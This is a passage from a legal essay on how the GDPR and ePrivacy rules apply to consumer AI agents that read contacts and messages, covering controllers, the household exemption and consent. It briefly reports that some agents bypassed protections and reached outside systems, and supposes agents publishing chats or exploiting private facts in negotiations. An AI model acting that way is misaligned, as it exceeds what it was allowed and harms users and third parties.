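The American judge Richard Posner argued in the *Washington Post* in 2005 that computer screening of communications doesn't invade privacy, because a computer isn't sentient. The same argument applies to agents. Software already scans most email for spam, and few people feel that this exposes their secrets. If an agent reads the message about asthma, uses none of it and keeps no copy, nothing changes for the flatmate. Calling that a harm could also make the word less useful for people who have lost money or a job.

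One reply is that the flatmate has lost control over who has the message, whatever happens next. That loss is a good reason to regulate the reading, and EU law supports this. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), a case about phone and internet records kept for the police, the CJEU held that an interference with privacy doesn't depend on whether the information is sensitive or anyone has been inconvenienced. But the loss is a weaker reason to pay compensation, because every unlawful copy involves some loss of control. Counting it automatically as damage would come close to compensating people for the infringement alone, which *Österreichische Post* rules out.

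Another reply is that people write less freely if they think a machine is reading. Jonathon Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped after the June 2013 revelations about US surveillance. Those readers may have feared the government, though, which is a much greater threat than a friend's agent. The effect also occurs only if people know about the reading. A flatmate who knows that an agent is in the group chat may stop mentioning health or money there, even if the agent never uses any of the messages.

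Posner's argument also assumes a machine that only sorts messages for people to read later, but an agent can act on what it reads. Suppose the user asks it to negotiate how to split the rent, and it pushes the flatmate harder because an earlier message mentioned a new, better-paid job. The flatmate loses money even though no human has seen the message in the agent's records or knows that it influenced the negotiation. In *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (2011), Ryan Calo counts the unanticipated use of information against the person it concerns as a harm, as happens here.

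The strongest reply is that the data could be misused later, because reading usually leaves a copy. In the German case from November 2025, an outside company that processed data for a music streaming service failed to delete all its copies when the contract ended. The leftover names and email addresses caused no visible harm until someone took them and offered them for sale on the dark web. An agent provider's logs could leak in the same way. Until that happens, the flatmate may have only a hypothetical fear, which doesn't entitle them to compensation, but the provider must already secure the data and delete it on time.

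## Who is responsible when an agent acts for a private user

The examples so far have assumed that the provider is the controller of the messages. It must answer the flatmate's questions and justify keeping the messages only if that assumption is correct. The provider could object that the user installed the agent, connected the accounts and set the task, and that it only carried out instructions. If that is right, the flatmate might have nobody to complain to, because the GDPR usually exempts the user.

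### The household exemption

Under Article 2(2)(c), the GDPR does not apply to processing by a natural person "in the course of a purely personal or household activity", and the UK GDPR has the same exemption. Recital 18, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives correspondence and holding addresses as examples, provided they have no connection to a professional or commercial activity. Looking up a plumber and correcting a sister's address match those examples almost exactly.

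The CJEU set the limits of the exemption in two cases under the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced. In 1998 Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, put up web pages for people preparing for confirmation. The pages described some of her colleagues and mentioned that one was working part-time because of an injury. According to the CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01 Bodil Lindqvist* (2003), identifying people on a web page is automatic processing. The judgment, as quoted by Out-Law, limits the exemption to activities in people's "private or family life". Lindqvist could not rely on it because she had made the data available to "an indefinite number of people". Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 6 November 2003, C-101/01, Lindqvist* applies the same reasoning to the GDPR.

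František Ryneš fixed a camera to his family's house in the Czech Republic after vandals had attacked it several times. It also filmed the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. In *Case C-212/13 Ryneš* (2014), the court held that a camera covering even part of a public space is directed outwards from the home, so its use is not "purely" personal. EU Law Analysis' *Bringing data protection home* (2014) points out that the ruling made Ryneš subject to data protection law but did not make his camera unlawful, since he could still argue that he had a legitimate interest in protecting his home. The court also accepted that letters and address books stay exempt even if they incidentally concern other people's private lives. This exemption covers most of what a private user asks an agent to do with contacts and messages.

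The landlord task is probably exempt too, if the tenant sends the chat only to whoever decides the dispute. Posting it on a public site that reviews landlords would not be exempt. If the landlord asks an agent to search the same chat, the landlord is a controller, because letting a flat for money is a commercial activity. Matt Robb's sale of one used keyboard was probably a personal activity, but regularly selling keyboards would not be.

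Consumers can lose the exemption by using a device they bought for the home. In *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), an English county court judge found that a man with a video doorbell and other security cameras had broken data protection law, partly because their microphones could pick up conversations well beyond his property.

An agent could also take a user outside the household exemption without the user's knowledge. Suppose the tenant tells it to "sort out the deposit" and it posts the chat on a public forum. Publishing is not a household activity, but the tenant never chose to publish. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that data protection law treats an agent as its controller's instrument, which determines who is liable for the processing but not whether the action was authorised or proportionate. In this example, liability is also unclear, because either the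 tenant or the company might be the controller.

### What the exemption leaves to the company

Under Recital 18, the GDPR still applies to "controllers or processors" that provide the means for household activities. The recital does not specify whether an agent's provider is a controller or a processor, a distinction that matters greatly to the sister.

| | The provider is a controller | The provider is only the user's processor |
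|---|---|---|
| Legal ground for reading her data | The provider needs one | The provider relies on the user, who is exempt and needs none |
| Her request for access or correction | The provider must answer | The provider need only help the user to answer |
| Security | The provider must protect the data | The same |
| A serious breach | The provider tells the regulator and the sister | The provider tells the user |
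| Compensation | The provider can owe it for breaking any of the rules | The provider can owe it only for breaking the rules on processors or disregarding instructions |

If the provider were a processor, it could pass her access request to the user, who has no duty to respond. Because only controllers have to answer access requests, she would also lose the claim that the CJEU recognised in *Brillen Rottler* for wrongly refused requests.

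The system of processors depends on a controller who can be held accountable. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) explains that the controller is in principle liable for a processor's violations, and that a processor needs the controller's consent to subcontract. A company in that position checks its suppliers because their mistakes can cost it money. Private users don't have that incentive, and few could check suppliers anyway.

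### Who decides why and how

Legally, the controller is whoever determines the purposes and means of the processing. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, distinguishes essential from non-essential means in its 2021 guidelines. Only a controller may decide the essential means, which include whose data a company uses, which data, for how long and who receives it. A processor may decide non-essential means, which are technical matters such as the hardware. The provider can't settle its role by contract. In *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain*, the ICO takes the view that the role depends on how the processing works in practice.

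The argument for treating the provider as a processor is that the user chooses the task and the data. The user wanted a plumber, connected the contacts and can disconnect them. On this view, the provider remains a processor even if the agent decides which data to look at first. The AEPD's guidelines support this view for organisations. If a company hires an entire agent service from another, the AEPD considers the supplier a processor, like the travel agency that books an employee's trip.

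When a user asks for a plumber's number, the provider's design largely determines whether the agent searches their messages for "boiler" and keeps the results in its memory for a year. These are essential means, and the user doesn't decide them. An employer can at least test the agent, negotiate the contract and restrict its access, and the AEPD expects it to document where the data goes, whereas a person at home accepts standard terms. In its *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO doubts that members of the public have the knowledge to govern an agent without help, and takes this as a reason for suppliers to do so before sale.

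It is even harder to argue that OpenAI is a processor when a dot looks for ways to be useful without being given a task. The user has agreed to the feature but has not asked for anything in particular, so OpenAI's software supplies both the immediate reason for reading a message and the method.

In *Google Spain* (2014), Google argued before the CJEU that it wasn't the controller of personal data in its search results because its software indexed web pages without distinguishing personal data from other data. The court disagreed and held that Google was a controller, reading the term broadly to give people "effective and complete protection". An agent provider whose software reads whatever the mailbox contains would have trouble making the same argument, especially if accepting it left the sister with no protection.

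For a consumer agent in the cloud, the provider therefore looks more like a controller than a processor, though the supporting cases concern older technology. OpenAI had divided its role along these lines before it launched dots. Its European privacy policy named an Irish OpenAI company as controller for individual ChatGPT users and did not cover data that OpenAI handles on behalf of business customers.

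### One task, several roles

A company can have different roles at different stages of data processing. In *Fashion ID* (C-40/17, 2019), a German online clothes shop put Facebook's Like button on its website. When someone opened a page, their browser sent data to Facebook, even if they never clicked the button and had no Facebook account. The CJEU held that the shop and Facebook were joint controllers for collecting and transmitting the data, since the shop had embedded the button to publicize its goods. *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (2025) describes the two companies as returning to separate roles after that first step. The shop was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards.

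Joint controllers don't have to share responsibility equally. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* adds that they must set out their roles for each processing activity in an arrangement between them. According to *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025), each needs a legitimate interest of its own if they rely on that ground.

Applied to the plumber task, with a cloud agent whose provider keeps some of the data, this gives roughly the following result.

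| Stage | Who mainly decides | The provider's likely role |
|---|---|---|
| The agent searches the contacts and then the messages | The user sets the goal, and the provider's design sets how far the search goes | Controller, jointly with the user |
| The provider stores the result in a history that the user can delete | The user | Perhaps only a processor |
| The agent remembers facts about the user's contacts to personalise later tasks | The provider | Controller |
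| The provider keeps logs to detect abuse | The provider | Controller |
| The provider uses the text to improve its models | The provider | Controller |

Calling the user a joint controller in the first row changes little in practice, because the exemption removes the user's duties but not the provider's. The last two rows are the clearest, because Article 28(10) treats even a provider that starts out as a processor as a controller for anything it does with the data for its own purposes. The second row is more doubtful, though setting a minimum storage period would bring the provider closer to being a controller.

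*Fashion ID* also gives non-users some support. The court thought that the shop's responsibility was even greater towards visitors without a Facebook account, because merely opening the page set off the processing. The flatmate did even less than those visitors, since he only wrote to a friend whose agent then read the message.

### Telling the people in the address book

Under Article 14, a controller that gets someone's data from another source must tell that person who it is, why it has the data and where the data came from, generally within a month. People can't exercise their rights over processing they don't know about, which the ICO calls "invisible processing".

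Taken literally, this would require the provider to write to the plumber, the Plummers and everyone else whose entry the agent read. The messages would be a nuisance, and each would reveal that the user has the recipient's details. Article 14 has an exception when notice would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, and providers will presumably rely on it. They must then protect people in other ways, including by making the information public. But a notice on Meta's website helps the sister only if she already suspects that her sibling uses Muse.

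Regulators don't always accept the argument that notifying people about the use of their data would take too much effort. In 2019 Poland's authority fined Bisnode, which compiled business data from public registers, about €220,000. Bisnode had emailed the people whose email addresses it held but, because of the cost, had not written to millions of others. An agent provider will often have a working phone number or email address for each contact, so it would have to argue mainly that notifying them would do more harm than good.

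### An agent that stays on the phone

When an organisation runs an agent entirely on its own equipment, the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) sees no other parties whose responsibility needs analysing. When a private user does the same at home, the only party left is the user, who is exempt from the GDPR under its household exemption. Like the maker of an offline address-book app, the agent's developer wrote the software but never receives the user's contacts. Recital 78 of the GDPR only encourages the makers of such products to take data protection into account.

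Lack of access to the data isn't a complete defence. In *Jehovan todistajat* (2018), the CJEU held that the Jehovah's Witnesses community in Finland was a joint controller of notes that members made while preaching from door to door, even if it never saw them. The community had organised and encouraged the preaching, which served its own aims. A developer that sells an offline agent has no comparable interest in finding the user a plumber, so it is probably not a controller.

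The same case is relevant to the encrypted version of Muse that Meta has promised. Being unable to read the data would not by itself end Meta's responsibility if Meta still decided, for its own purposes, what data Muse keeps.

If the agent runs entirely on the phone, the Plummers may have nobody to send an access request to. They also have less need to send one, because no company holds their details. This changes if the app sends the developer reports containing personal data, because the developer would then be the controller of that data.

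### The other companies involved

If the provider sends the text of a message to an outside company that runs the model, the AEPD treats that company as a processor as long as it handles the data only for that task. The AEPD gives retraining and security as examples of purposes that may go beyond the task and for which the company needs its own justification. Keeping logs to monitor abuse could be another such purpose.

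An email company that hands over a mailbox through a connector already has its own responsibilities for the mail. The AEPD regards a transfer to another organisation that uses the data for its own purposes as one between controllers, and gives the example of a clinic whose agent sends data to an insurer. Under *Fashion ID*, the email company and the agent provider might be jointly responsible for the transfer itself, since the connector makes the email service more attractive. But the user asks for this transfer, whereas the shop's visitors didn't know about theirs, which weakens the comparison. If an agent only reads a messaging app's screen, the company behind the app has made no decision about the transfer.

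Apple and Google set the permissions on phones, but they don't decide why another company's agent reads the contacts, so they are unlikely to be controllers for that reading. When Siri or Gemini sends personal data to its maker's servers, Apple or Google is in the same position as any other agent provider. If the GDPR applied to the Doubao phone, ZTE's position would be somewhere in between. ZTE had to sign ByteDance's software before the assistant could tap on other apps, and it did so to sell phones, which is fairly close to what the clothes shop did.

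An agent can also involve companies that the user did not choose. The AEPD warns that an agent seeking access to a news service, for example, might give consent or enter into a contract on the user's behalf, creating a relationship with a new controller.

### An agent at work

This uncertainty about the user does not arise when an employee uses an agent for work. The employer is the controller because it decides why the work is done, and the agent is one of its means. In February 2026 the Dutch data protection authority warned that organisations remain fully accountable for the risks of highly autonomous agents, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance*.

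The employer still has to work out everyone else's role, and can again use the AEPD's comparison with a person doing the same work. Under the AEPD's analysis, a service that only supplies opening hours and can't link the request to anyone has no role under data protection law. A translation service that receives a customer's letter is a processor. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a provider deploying an agent for a business client needs to decide and document whether it is a controller, a processor or a joint controller.

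Suppose an employee of a letting agency connects the work mailbox to a personal Muse account to get through tenants' complaints faster. The household exemption doesn't apply, because the work is professional. The tenants' messages go to Meta on consumer terms, without the contract that Article 28 requires between a controller and its processor. The ICO expects such problems where staff experiment with agents, since this may quickly lead to personal information being processed in ways nobody anticipated.

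The letting agency would probably remain responsible, because its employee was trying to do the job. An employee who takes data for their own purposes, by contrast, can become a separate controller. In *Morrisons* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket was not liable for an employee who published colleagues' payroll data out of a grudge. The agency also has a duty to secure the mailbox, which arguably includes controlling which outside agents can connect to it.

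### Could the agent itself be the controller?

Ana Beduschi, a law professor at the University of Exeter, argues that agents do not determine the means of processing, even though they choose their own steps. In the university's *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds*, she calls agents "tools, albeit sophisticated ones", which people or organisations deploy. She accepts that agents may shape the processing by selecting methods and the order of tasks, and that this can make it harder for people to access their data or have it erased.

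Beduschi is right about the legal position. A controller under Article 4 is a person, a public authority or some other body, and the ICO also considers that agents are not legal entities and should not be treated as such. An agent also has no money to pay a fine, so making it responsible would mainly benefit the company behind it.

Beduschi's argument doesn't settle who is responsible in the home, because it isn't obvious who "deploys" Muse when Meta runs it and the user switches it on. Beduschi wants deployers to assess the effects on people's rights, audit what the system produces and report incidents. A tenant looking for a plumber will do none of this, so if those duties are to have any effect for consumer agents, the provider has to carry them out.

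### The ICO's actions in autumn 2026

The ICO announced on 8 October that ten AI developers, including Meta, OpenAI, Google and Apple, had changed or promised to change how they handle personal data. It had also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments, after reports that some agents had bypassed protections and reached outside systems. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

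On the same day, the ICO opened a call for evidence on agents, which ran until 20 November. The 37-page document sets out how the regulator interprets the law on six themes, including accountability and lawful processing. The document isn't binding, but the responses will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when enforcing the law (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The ICO had already promised the government in May that it would produce dedicated guidance on agentic AI during 2026/27.

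*UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) counts 30 requests for evidence, five of them on accountability. One concerns what developers should tell deployers so that deployers can set out who is a controller and who is a processor. A business that buys an agent could use that information, but the distinction has little practical meaning for a private user, and the sister would never receive the information.

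In November the ICO reminded developers of consumer agents about their data protection responsibilities and set out what it called its initial expectations. In a later statement on Muse, on 24 November, it wrote that Meta, "like any organisation developing or deploying AI agents", is responsible for making its products comply fully with UK data protection law. The ICO didn't call Meta a controller or a processor. But it appears to regard Meta as a controller for at least part of what Muse does, because it demanded understanding and control for the wider public, which a company acting only as a processor wouldn't owe them.

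The monitoring scheme that Meta accepted is meant to let the ICO scrutinise the technology, the user experience and feedback as Muse develops. The scheme is voluntary, so Meta could leave it without breaking the law, though the ICO would keep its ordinary powers to demand information and impose fines. User feedback is a poor way to learn about harm to non-users, who often don't know that Muse has read their messages. The statement doesn't commit Meta or the ICO to publishing the reports.

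## What permission the law requires before an agent reads a device

A provider whose agent reads data on a phone must meet two legal requirements. The device-access rule requires the user's consent before anyone reads information stored on the phone, unless the reading is strictly necessary for a service the user asked for. The GDPR then requires a lawful basis, one of the six grounds in Article 6, for whatever the provider does with the personal data. The user's consent is enough for the device-access rule, which protects the user's own device, but the lawful basis must also cover everyone else whose data the agent reads, such as the user's sister or landlord.

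### The device-access rule

The rule is Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 EU law, and it covers both storing information on a device and gaining access to information already there. Hunton's *EDPB publishes guidelines to clarify scope of EU cookie notice* points out that it applies to more than cookies, though most people know it only as the reason for cookie banners. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) finished its guidelines on the rule's scope in October 2024. Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) warns that the EDPB's very wide reading of words such as "access" may have unintended consequences.

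The rule applies whether or not the information is personal and whoever stored it, so it covers contacts that the user typed in. When the EDPB (2023) announced the guidelines, it listed local processing among the techniques they discuss. An app's maker gains access to stored information even if the app searches the contacts on the phone and sends the maker only the result. It is doubtful that any company gains access if nothing leaves the phone.

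The rule applies only to the user's device. It covers an agent that reads email in the phone's mail app, but not one that reads the same email through a connector, because the mail company's server isn't the user's device. An agent that uses a connector has to meet only the GDPR test.

The closest guidance on what an assistant may read without consent concerns voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri. In 2021 the EDPB considered four common purposes: carrying out requests, improving the machine learning model, identifying speakers by their voices, and profiling people for personalised content or advertising. Carrying out a request needs no consent under the device-access rule, as long as the access is strictly necessary for it. Storing or accessing the information for any other purpose does, according to IR Global's *Alexa, Siri, tell me how you comply with GDPR…*

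In the plumber task, searching the contacts meets this standard. Uploading the whole address book doesn't, because a search on the phone would have found the number. If that search fails and the agent searches the messages, the provider can argue that the user's request for a number wasn't limited to the contacts, and that the messages were the only place left to look. The agent could avoid the argument by asking the user first. A dot that reads files on its owner's laptop while looking for ways to be useful has no explicit request to rely on, so OpenAI would need consent. A provider also needs consent to collect screenshots from the phone to improve its models, and can't rely on legitimate interests instead.

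National authorities enforce this rule themselves. Under the GDPR, by contrast, the Irish regulator leads most cases about companies with their EU headquarters in Ireland, such as Meta.

Britain's equivalent is in the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003 (PECR). *AdTech 3.0* (13 November 2026), an ICO report on online advertising, concludes that language models and agents don't create a new set of data protection requirements, though they can change how organisations need to apply the existing ones. PECR still applies wherever advertising involves storing or reading information on a device. The report doesn't settle how much of a phone an agent may read to do a task, but a shopping agent that also read the phone to choose advertisements would need consent for the advertising. A 2025 Act added exceptions to PECR, such as one for visitor statistics, but none of them fits an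 agent reading messages. The Act also raised the maximum fine under PECR to the UK GDPR level of £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may change the device-access rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that would move the rule for personal data on an individual's device into the GDPR as a new Article 88a. On 21 October 2026 the member states' governments rejected this move in the negotiating position they agreed in the Council. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council text lists 6 cookie purposes that would need no consent*, reports that the Council would keep the rule in the ePrivacy Directive with a closed list of six purposes that need no consent, including providing a service the user asked for, counting a site's audience and keeping a service secure.

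None of this is law, and negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position. The file has drawn more than 1,000 amendments there, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects Parliament's position in February 2027 and reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) also wants to keep the rule in ePrivacy law, with narrow and verifiable limits on access without consent. The present Article 5(3) will therefore govern agents for some time.

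Under the Council's wording, access without consent would have to be "solely related to and strictly necessary for" a listed purpose, so a provider could hardly read messages both for a task and for model training. But the same sentence would also make later processing of personal data for the same purpose lawful. Taken literally, this could mean that a provider that read the sister's messages because the user asked it to needs no separate ground for handling her data. The drafters probably had shopping baskets and visitor counts in mind, where the data is about the person using the device.

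Another new article would let companies rely on legitimate interests to process personal data when they develop or operate AI systems (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Many providers already do this, so the article would mainly reduce doubt about whether the law allows it.

### Consent, contract or legitimate interests

Three of the six grounds in Article 6 rarely fit a consumer agent: legal obligation, someone's vital interests, and a public task. That leaves consent, contract and legitimate interests.

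The contract ground covers processing that is necessary to perform a contract with the person the data is about. It suits the user's own data in all three tasks, because the user signed up for an agent and then told it what to do. But the CJEU held in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) that the processing must be objectively indispensable to the contract's purpose, so a company can't make processing necessary just by writing it into its terms.

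The Data Protection Commission (2023), Ireland's regulator, applied a similar standard when it fined WhatsApp €5.5 million. WhatsApp had relied on its contract with users to justify processing their data for service improvement and security. *Inquiry into WhatsApp Ireland Ltd*, a page by the regulator, describes such processing as "central to the bargain" between users and the service. The regulator was at first willing to accept WhatsApp's justification, but the European Data Protection Board overruled it. An agent provider can therefore rely on its contract with the user to read a diary before booking a dentist, but probably not to use the diary to improve its models.

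The contract ground doesn't cover the plumber, the landlord or the sister, because none of them has a contract with the provider.

| Task | The user's own data | Other people's data |
|---|---|---|
| Find the plumber's number | Contract | Legitimate interests, with a strong case for the plumber and a weaker one for anyone whose entry the agent reads needlessly |
| Save the landlord chat | Contract | Legitimate interests, with a strong case for messages about the deposit and a weak one for the flatmate's group chat |
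| Correct the sister's address | Contract | Legitimate interests, which her own interest in a correct address supports |

Consent is more useful for uses beyond the task, such as training a model on the user's conversations. It is a poor legal basis for the task itself, because users can withdraw it at any time and the agent can't do the task without the data. A provider must also choose its legal basis in advance and tell people what it is, so it can't easily switch after a complaint.

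### When a permission prompt counts as consent

Article 4 of the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a clear action. The device-access rule uses the same standard. Tapping "Allow" is a clear action, but the CJEU held in *Planet49* (2019) that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked is not. If a provider shipped its agent with access to notifications switched on by default, as one Meta employee thought had happened with Muse, the provider could not treat the user's silence as consent.

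Phone prompts meet the other requirements less well. A typical contacts prompt names the app and the kind of data, and an iPhone also shows a short explanation written by the developer. The prompt usually leaves out how long the provider keeps the data, who else receives it and whether it will be used to train a model. Apple and Google designed these prompts to control what software can access. France's data protection authority distinguishes such technical permissions from consent in its 2024 recommendations on mobile apps.

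A permission prompt can still be part of valid consent. For example, the agent's screen might first explain that it will search the contacts for a plumber, send the matching entries to the provider and delete them after the task. If the user then taps "Allow" in the phone's prompt, and could have refused without losing unrelated features, the two screens together probably meet the standard for valid consent. Apple's new option to choose folders on the Mac makes a permission more specific about the data, but not about the purpose.

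The EDPB's work on voice assistants gives an idea of what "freely given" consent requires. Mondaq's *European Data Protection Board issues draft guidance on virtual voice assistants* (2021) says that an assistant that recognises users by their voiceprints must also offer equivalent functions without them. Several agent makers sell assistants, email and video streaming. The EDPB also objected to bundling an assistant with either of the other two under one account, because the privacy policy becomes too long and complicated to be transparent.

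An "always allow" permission can be valid because the GDPR sets no expiry date for consent. A user who always lets an agent read the calendar to avoid double bookings has agreed to one clear purpose. That consent could last for years if it is as easy to withdraw as it was to give. An "always allow" permission fails if its purpose is open-ended, if it combines choices the user might want to make separately, or if the provider later adds abilities the user had never heard of.

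Matt Robb gave Muse a single permission that covered both using his Marketplace profile and giving out his address, so it would probably fail the GDPR standard for consent to the disclosure. That alone wouldn't make the disclosure unlawful, because Meta might argue that giving a buyer the pickup address was necessary for the service Robb had asked for. That argument is harder to make because no one had arranged a pickup time.

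The controller must also be able to prove consent. When Jason Aten and Meta disagreed about whether he had connected his messages to Muse, neither could show the public what he had approved. If the GDPR had applied and Meta had relied on his consent, Meta would have had to prove that he gave it.

### People who never agreed

The user's "Allow" doesn't count as consent from the sister. She could consent herself, but the provider would have to contact her first, and she might reasonably ask how it got her details. For non-users the provider is therefore left with legitimate interests, which requires it to meet three conditions:

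- The provider or someone else has a legitimate interest in the processing.
- The processing is necessary for that interest, so a less intrusive method wouldn't work about as well.
- The interests and rights of the person whose data it is don't override that interest.

The CJEU set out this test in *Rīgas satiksme* (2017). A taxi passenger in Riga had opened a door into a passing trolleybus and scratched it, and the trolleybus company wanted the passenger's details from the police so that it could sue. The court accepted that wanting to bring a claim is a legitimate interest, which helps with the landlord task. The interest can belong to a third party, so the provider can also rely on the user's wish to find a plumber.

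Careless agents are most likely to fail the necessity requirement. An agent searching contacts for "plum" will find it hard to avoid reading the Plummers' entries, but it can easily avoid reading all 412 contacts. An agent asked about the deposit needs to read the chat with the landlord, but it doesn't need to export the flatmates' group chat.

Much of the balancing step depends on what people could reasonably expect, as in Nissenbaum's theory. That favours looking up the plumber's work number and counts against reading the flatmate's complaint about money. The provider's case is weaker still if it keeps the complaint to personalise later answers, and weaker again if the person is a child, whose interests Article 6 singles out. A parent's phone may hold a great deal about other people's children. In Britain, the 2025 Act exempts a list of interests from balancing, including responding to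 emergencies and preventing crime, but not running errands.

If the provider relies on legitimate interests, the sister also has a right to object under Article 21. Once she objects, the provider must stop using her data unless it has compelling reasons to continue or needs the data for legal claims. To honour her objection, it would have to recognise her in the accounts of everyone who knows her, which means keeping some identifier for her even though she wanted the company to have nothing about her.

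People can object to the processing of their data only if they know about it. The exception for disproportionate effort in Article 14 of the GDPR may excuse a provider from telling everyone in an address book, but that excuse is weaker when the agent is already writing to the person. If a provider uses someone's details to communicate with them, Article 14 requires it to inform them no later than the first message. An agent that texts the plumber to arrange a visit could easily include a link to a notice.

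### The WhatsApp decision

In August 2021, the Irish regulator decided a case involving WhatsApp, which had read address books containing non-users' details. The regulator had opened its inquiry in December 2018 after complaints from both users and non-users. A WhatsApp feature checks the numbers in a user's contacts to find which belong to other WhatsApp users. WhatsApp kept each non-user's number only briefly, then replaced it with a "lossy hash", a code that could stand for any of at least 16 numbers.

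WhatsApp argued that it handled non-users' numbers only as a processor on behalf of its users, according to The Journal (2021). A&L Goodbody's *WhatsApp decision considers scope of transparency obligations under the GDPR* explains that the regulator rejected this argument because WhatsApp alone decided the core aspects of the processing. The regulator also found that a phone number is personal data even if the company has no wish to identify its owner, because the test is whether the company has means of doing so that it could reasonably be expected to use.

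WhatsApp had not given non-users any of the information that Article 14 requires. The regulator held that even if the exception for disproportionate effort applied, WhatsApp would still have to make the information public. WhatsApp objected that this was disproportionate, but the regulator answered that WhatsApp processed so little data about non-users that describing it should not be burdensome. An agent provider would have much more to describe. According to Hausfeld's *Irish data protection authority fines WhatsApp €225 million for GDPR breaches*, the regulator also dismissed the suggestion that non-users could ask a user to delete their details. A provider that told the sister to take the matter up with her sibling would be suggesting much the same thing.

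The Irish regulator had proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. The EDPB, which settles disputes between national authorities, told it to raise the amount, and the fine became €225 million. Much of the case concerned poor information for users, so the total doesn't show how large a fine for ignoring non-users alone would be. But the EDPB's *Décision contraignante n° 01/2021* (2021) records that the regulator treated the Article 14 breach as the "gravest infringement".

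The EDPB also overruled the regulator on the lossy hashes, finding that they were personal data because WhatsApp could still single people out using other data it held. That finding may be open to challenge after *EDPS v SRB* (2025), in which the CJEU held that data with names replaced by codes isn't necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it. This argument would do little to help agent providers, because their models process names and messages in plain text.

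WhatsApp's challenge to the EDPB's decision is still undecided. The EU's General Court dismissed it as inadmissible in December 2022, but the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026) set that dismissal aside on 10 February. The General Court must now rule on the merits, including whether WhatsApp broke the rules. Until then, the decision is good evidence of how regulators would approach an agent that reads contacts, but a court could overturn part of the reasoning.

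An agent provider could also try to distinguish the WhatsApp case, because WhatsApp checked numbers for a feature of its own network, whereas an agent looks for a plumber because the user wants one. This difference makes the argument that the provider is a processor somewhat stronger, at least for a narrow search that retains no data.

### Health, beliefs and sexuality in message threads

Legitimate interests alone isn't enough to process special category data. Article 9 prohibits the processing unless one of its own exceptions applies. The category includes data about health, beliefs, sexuality, ethnic origin, political opinions and trade union membership. People often mention these things in messages, as the flatmate did when writing about asthma.

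A message can be special category data even if it reveals the sensitive fact only indirectly. In C-184/20 (*OT*, 2022), Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded body to declare private interests, and the authorities published such declarations online, including the name of the person's partner. The CJEU held that publishing the name was processing of special category data, because a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, "Sam (AA meeting)" in an address book is health data about Sam, and a message arranging a lift to Friday prayers reveals a religious belief.

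If this applied without limits, it would cover nearly everything, since even a surname can suggest someone's religion or ethnic origin. British courts don't have to follow *OT*, and the ICO's guidance focuses more on how certain an inference is and whether the organisation draws it deliberately. *AdTech 3.0* warns that AI systems may combine what people write with their behaviour and other signals, and infer things those people wouldn't reasonably expect. The ICO expects organisations to understand which inferences affect the advertisements people see and whether those inferences involve special category data.

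Long message threads create a further problem under EU law. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, the CJEU ruled on companies that collect sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time of collection. It held that if even one item is sensitive, the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set unless an exception applies. An agent that loads a year of messages into a model's context to find one phone number comes close to this situation.

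Few of the exceptions in Article 9 would help with the flatmate's message:

| Exception | Would it cover the message about asthma? |
|---|---|
| Explicit consent | Only if the flatmate gives it, since the user can't |
| Data the person has manifestly made public | No, because a message to a friend isn't public |
| Legal claims | Yes, if the asthma matters to the dispute, for example a claim about a broken boiler |
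| Vital interests | Only in an emergency in which the flatmate can't consent |

In the landlord task, the exception for legal claims could therefore cover relevant health information in the exported chat. When a user only wants a plumber, no exception applies. The Digital Omnibus might change this in part. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* lists safeguards for using sensitive data in AI model training among the Council's amendments, but training is a different purpose from doing a task.

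On a strict reading, a cloud agent can't lawfully read most people's messages. Providers can reply that the same reading would outlaw ordinary webmail, which also stores and scans messages about people's health. They could also cite *GC and Others* (2019), in which the CJEU applied the prohibition to Google's search engine only within the limits of its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Google didn't have to check every page in advance, but it did have to consider requests to remove sensitive results. The comparison is imperfect because a search engine indexes pages that are already public, while the flatmate's message was private.

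The reply is reasonable when a model passes over the asthma message while looking for a phone number. It wouldn't protect a provider whose agent saves "flatmate has asthma" to its memory, because the agent has then picked out the health information and kept it.

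## Purpose limitation: whether data read for one task may be used for another

An agent that saves "flatmate has asthma" while looking for a plumber could use that fact months later, for example when the user asks for help choosing a new flatmate. The GDPR's purpose limitation principle governs such later uses and binds the provider wherever it is a controller. Users may reread old messages for any private purpose under the household exemption.

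### Stating a purpose

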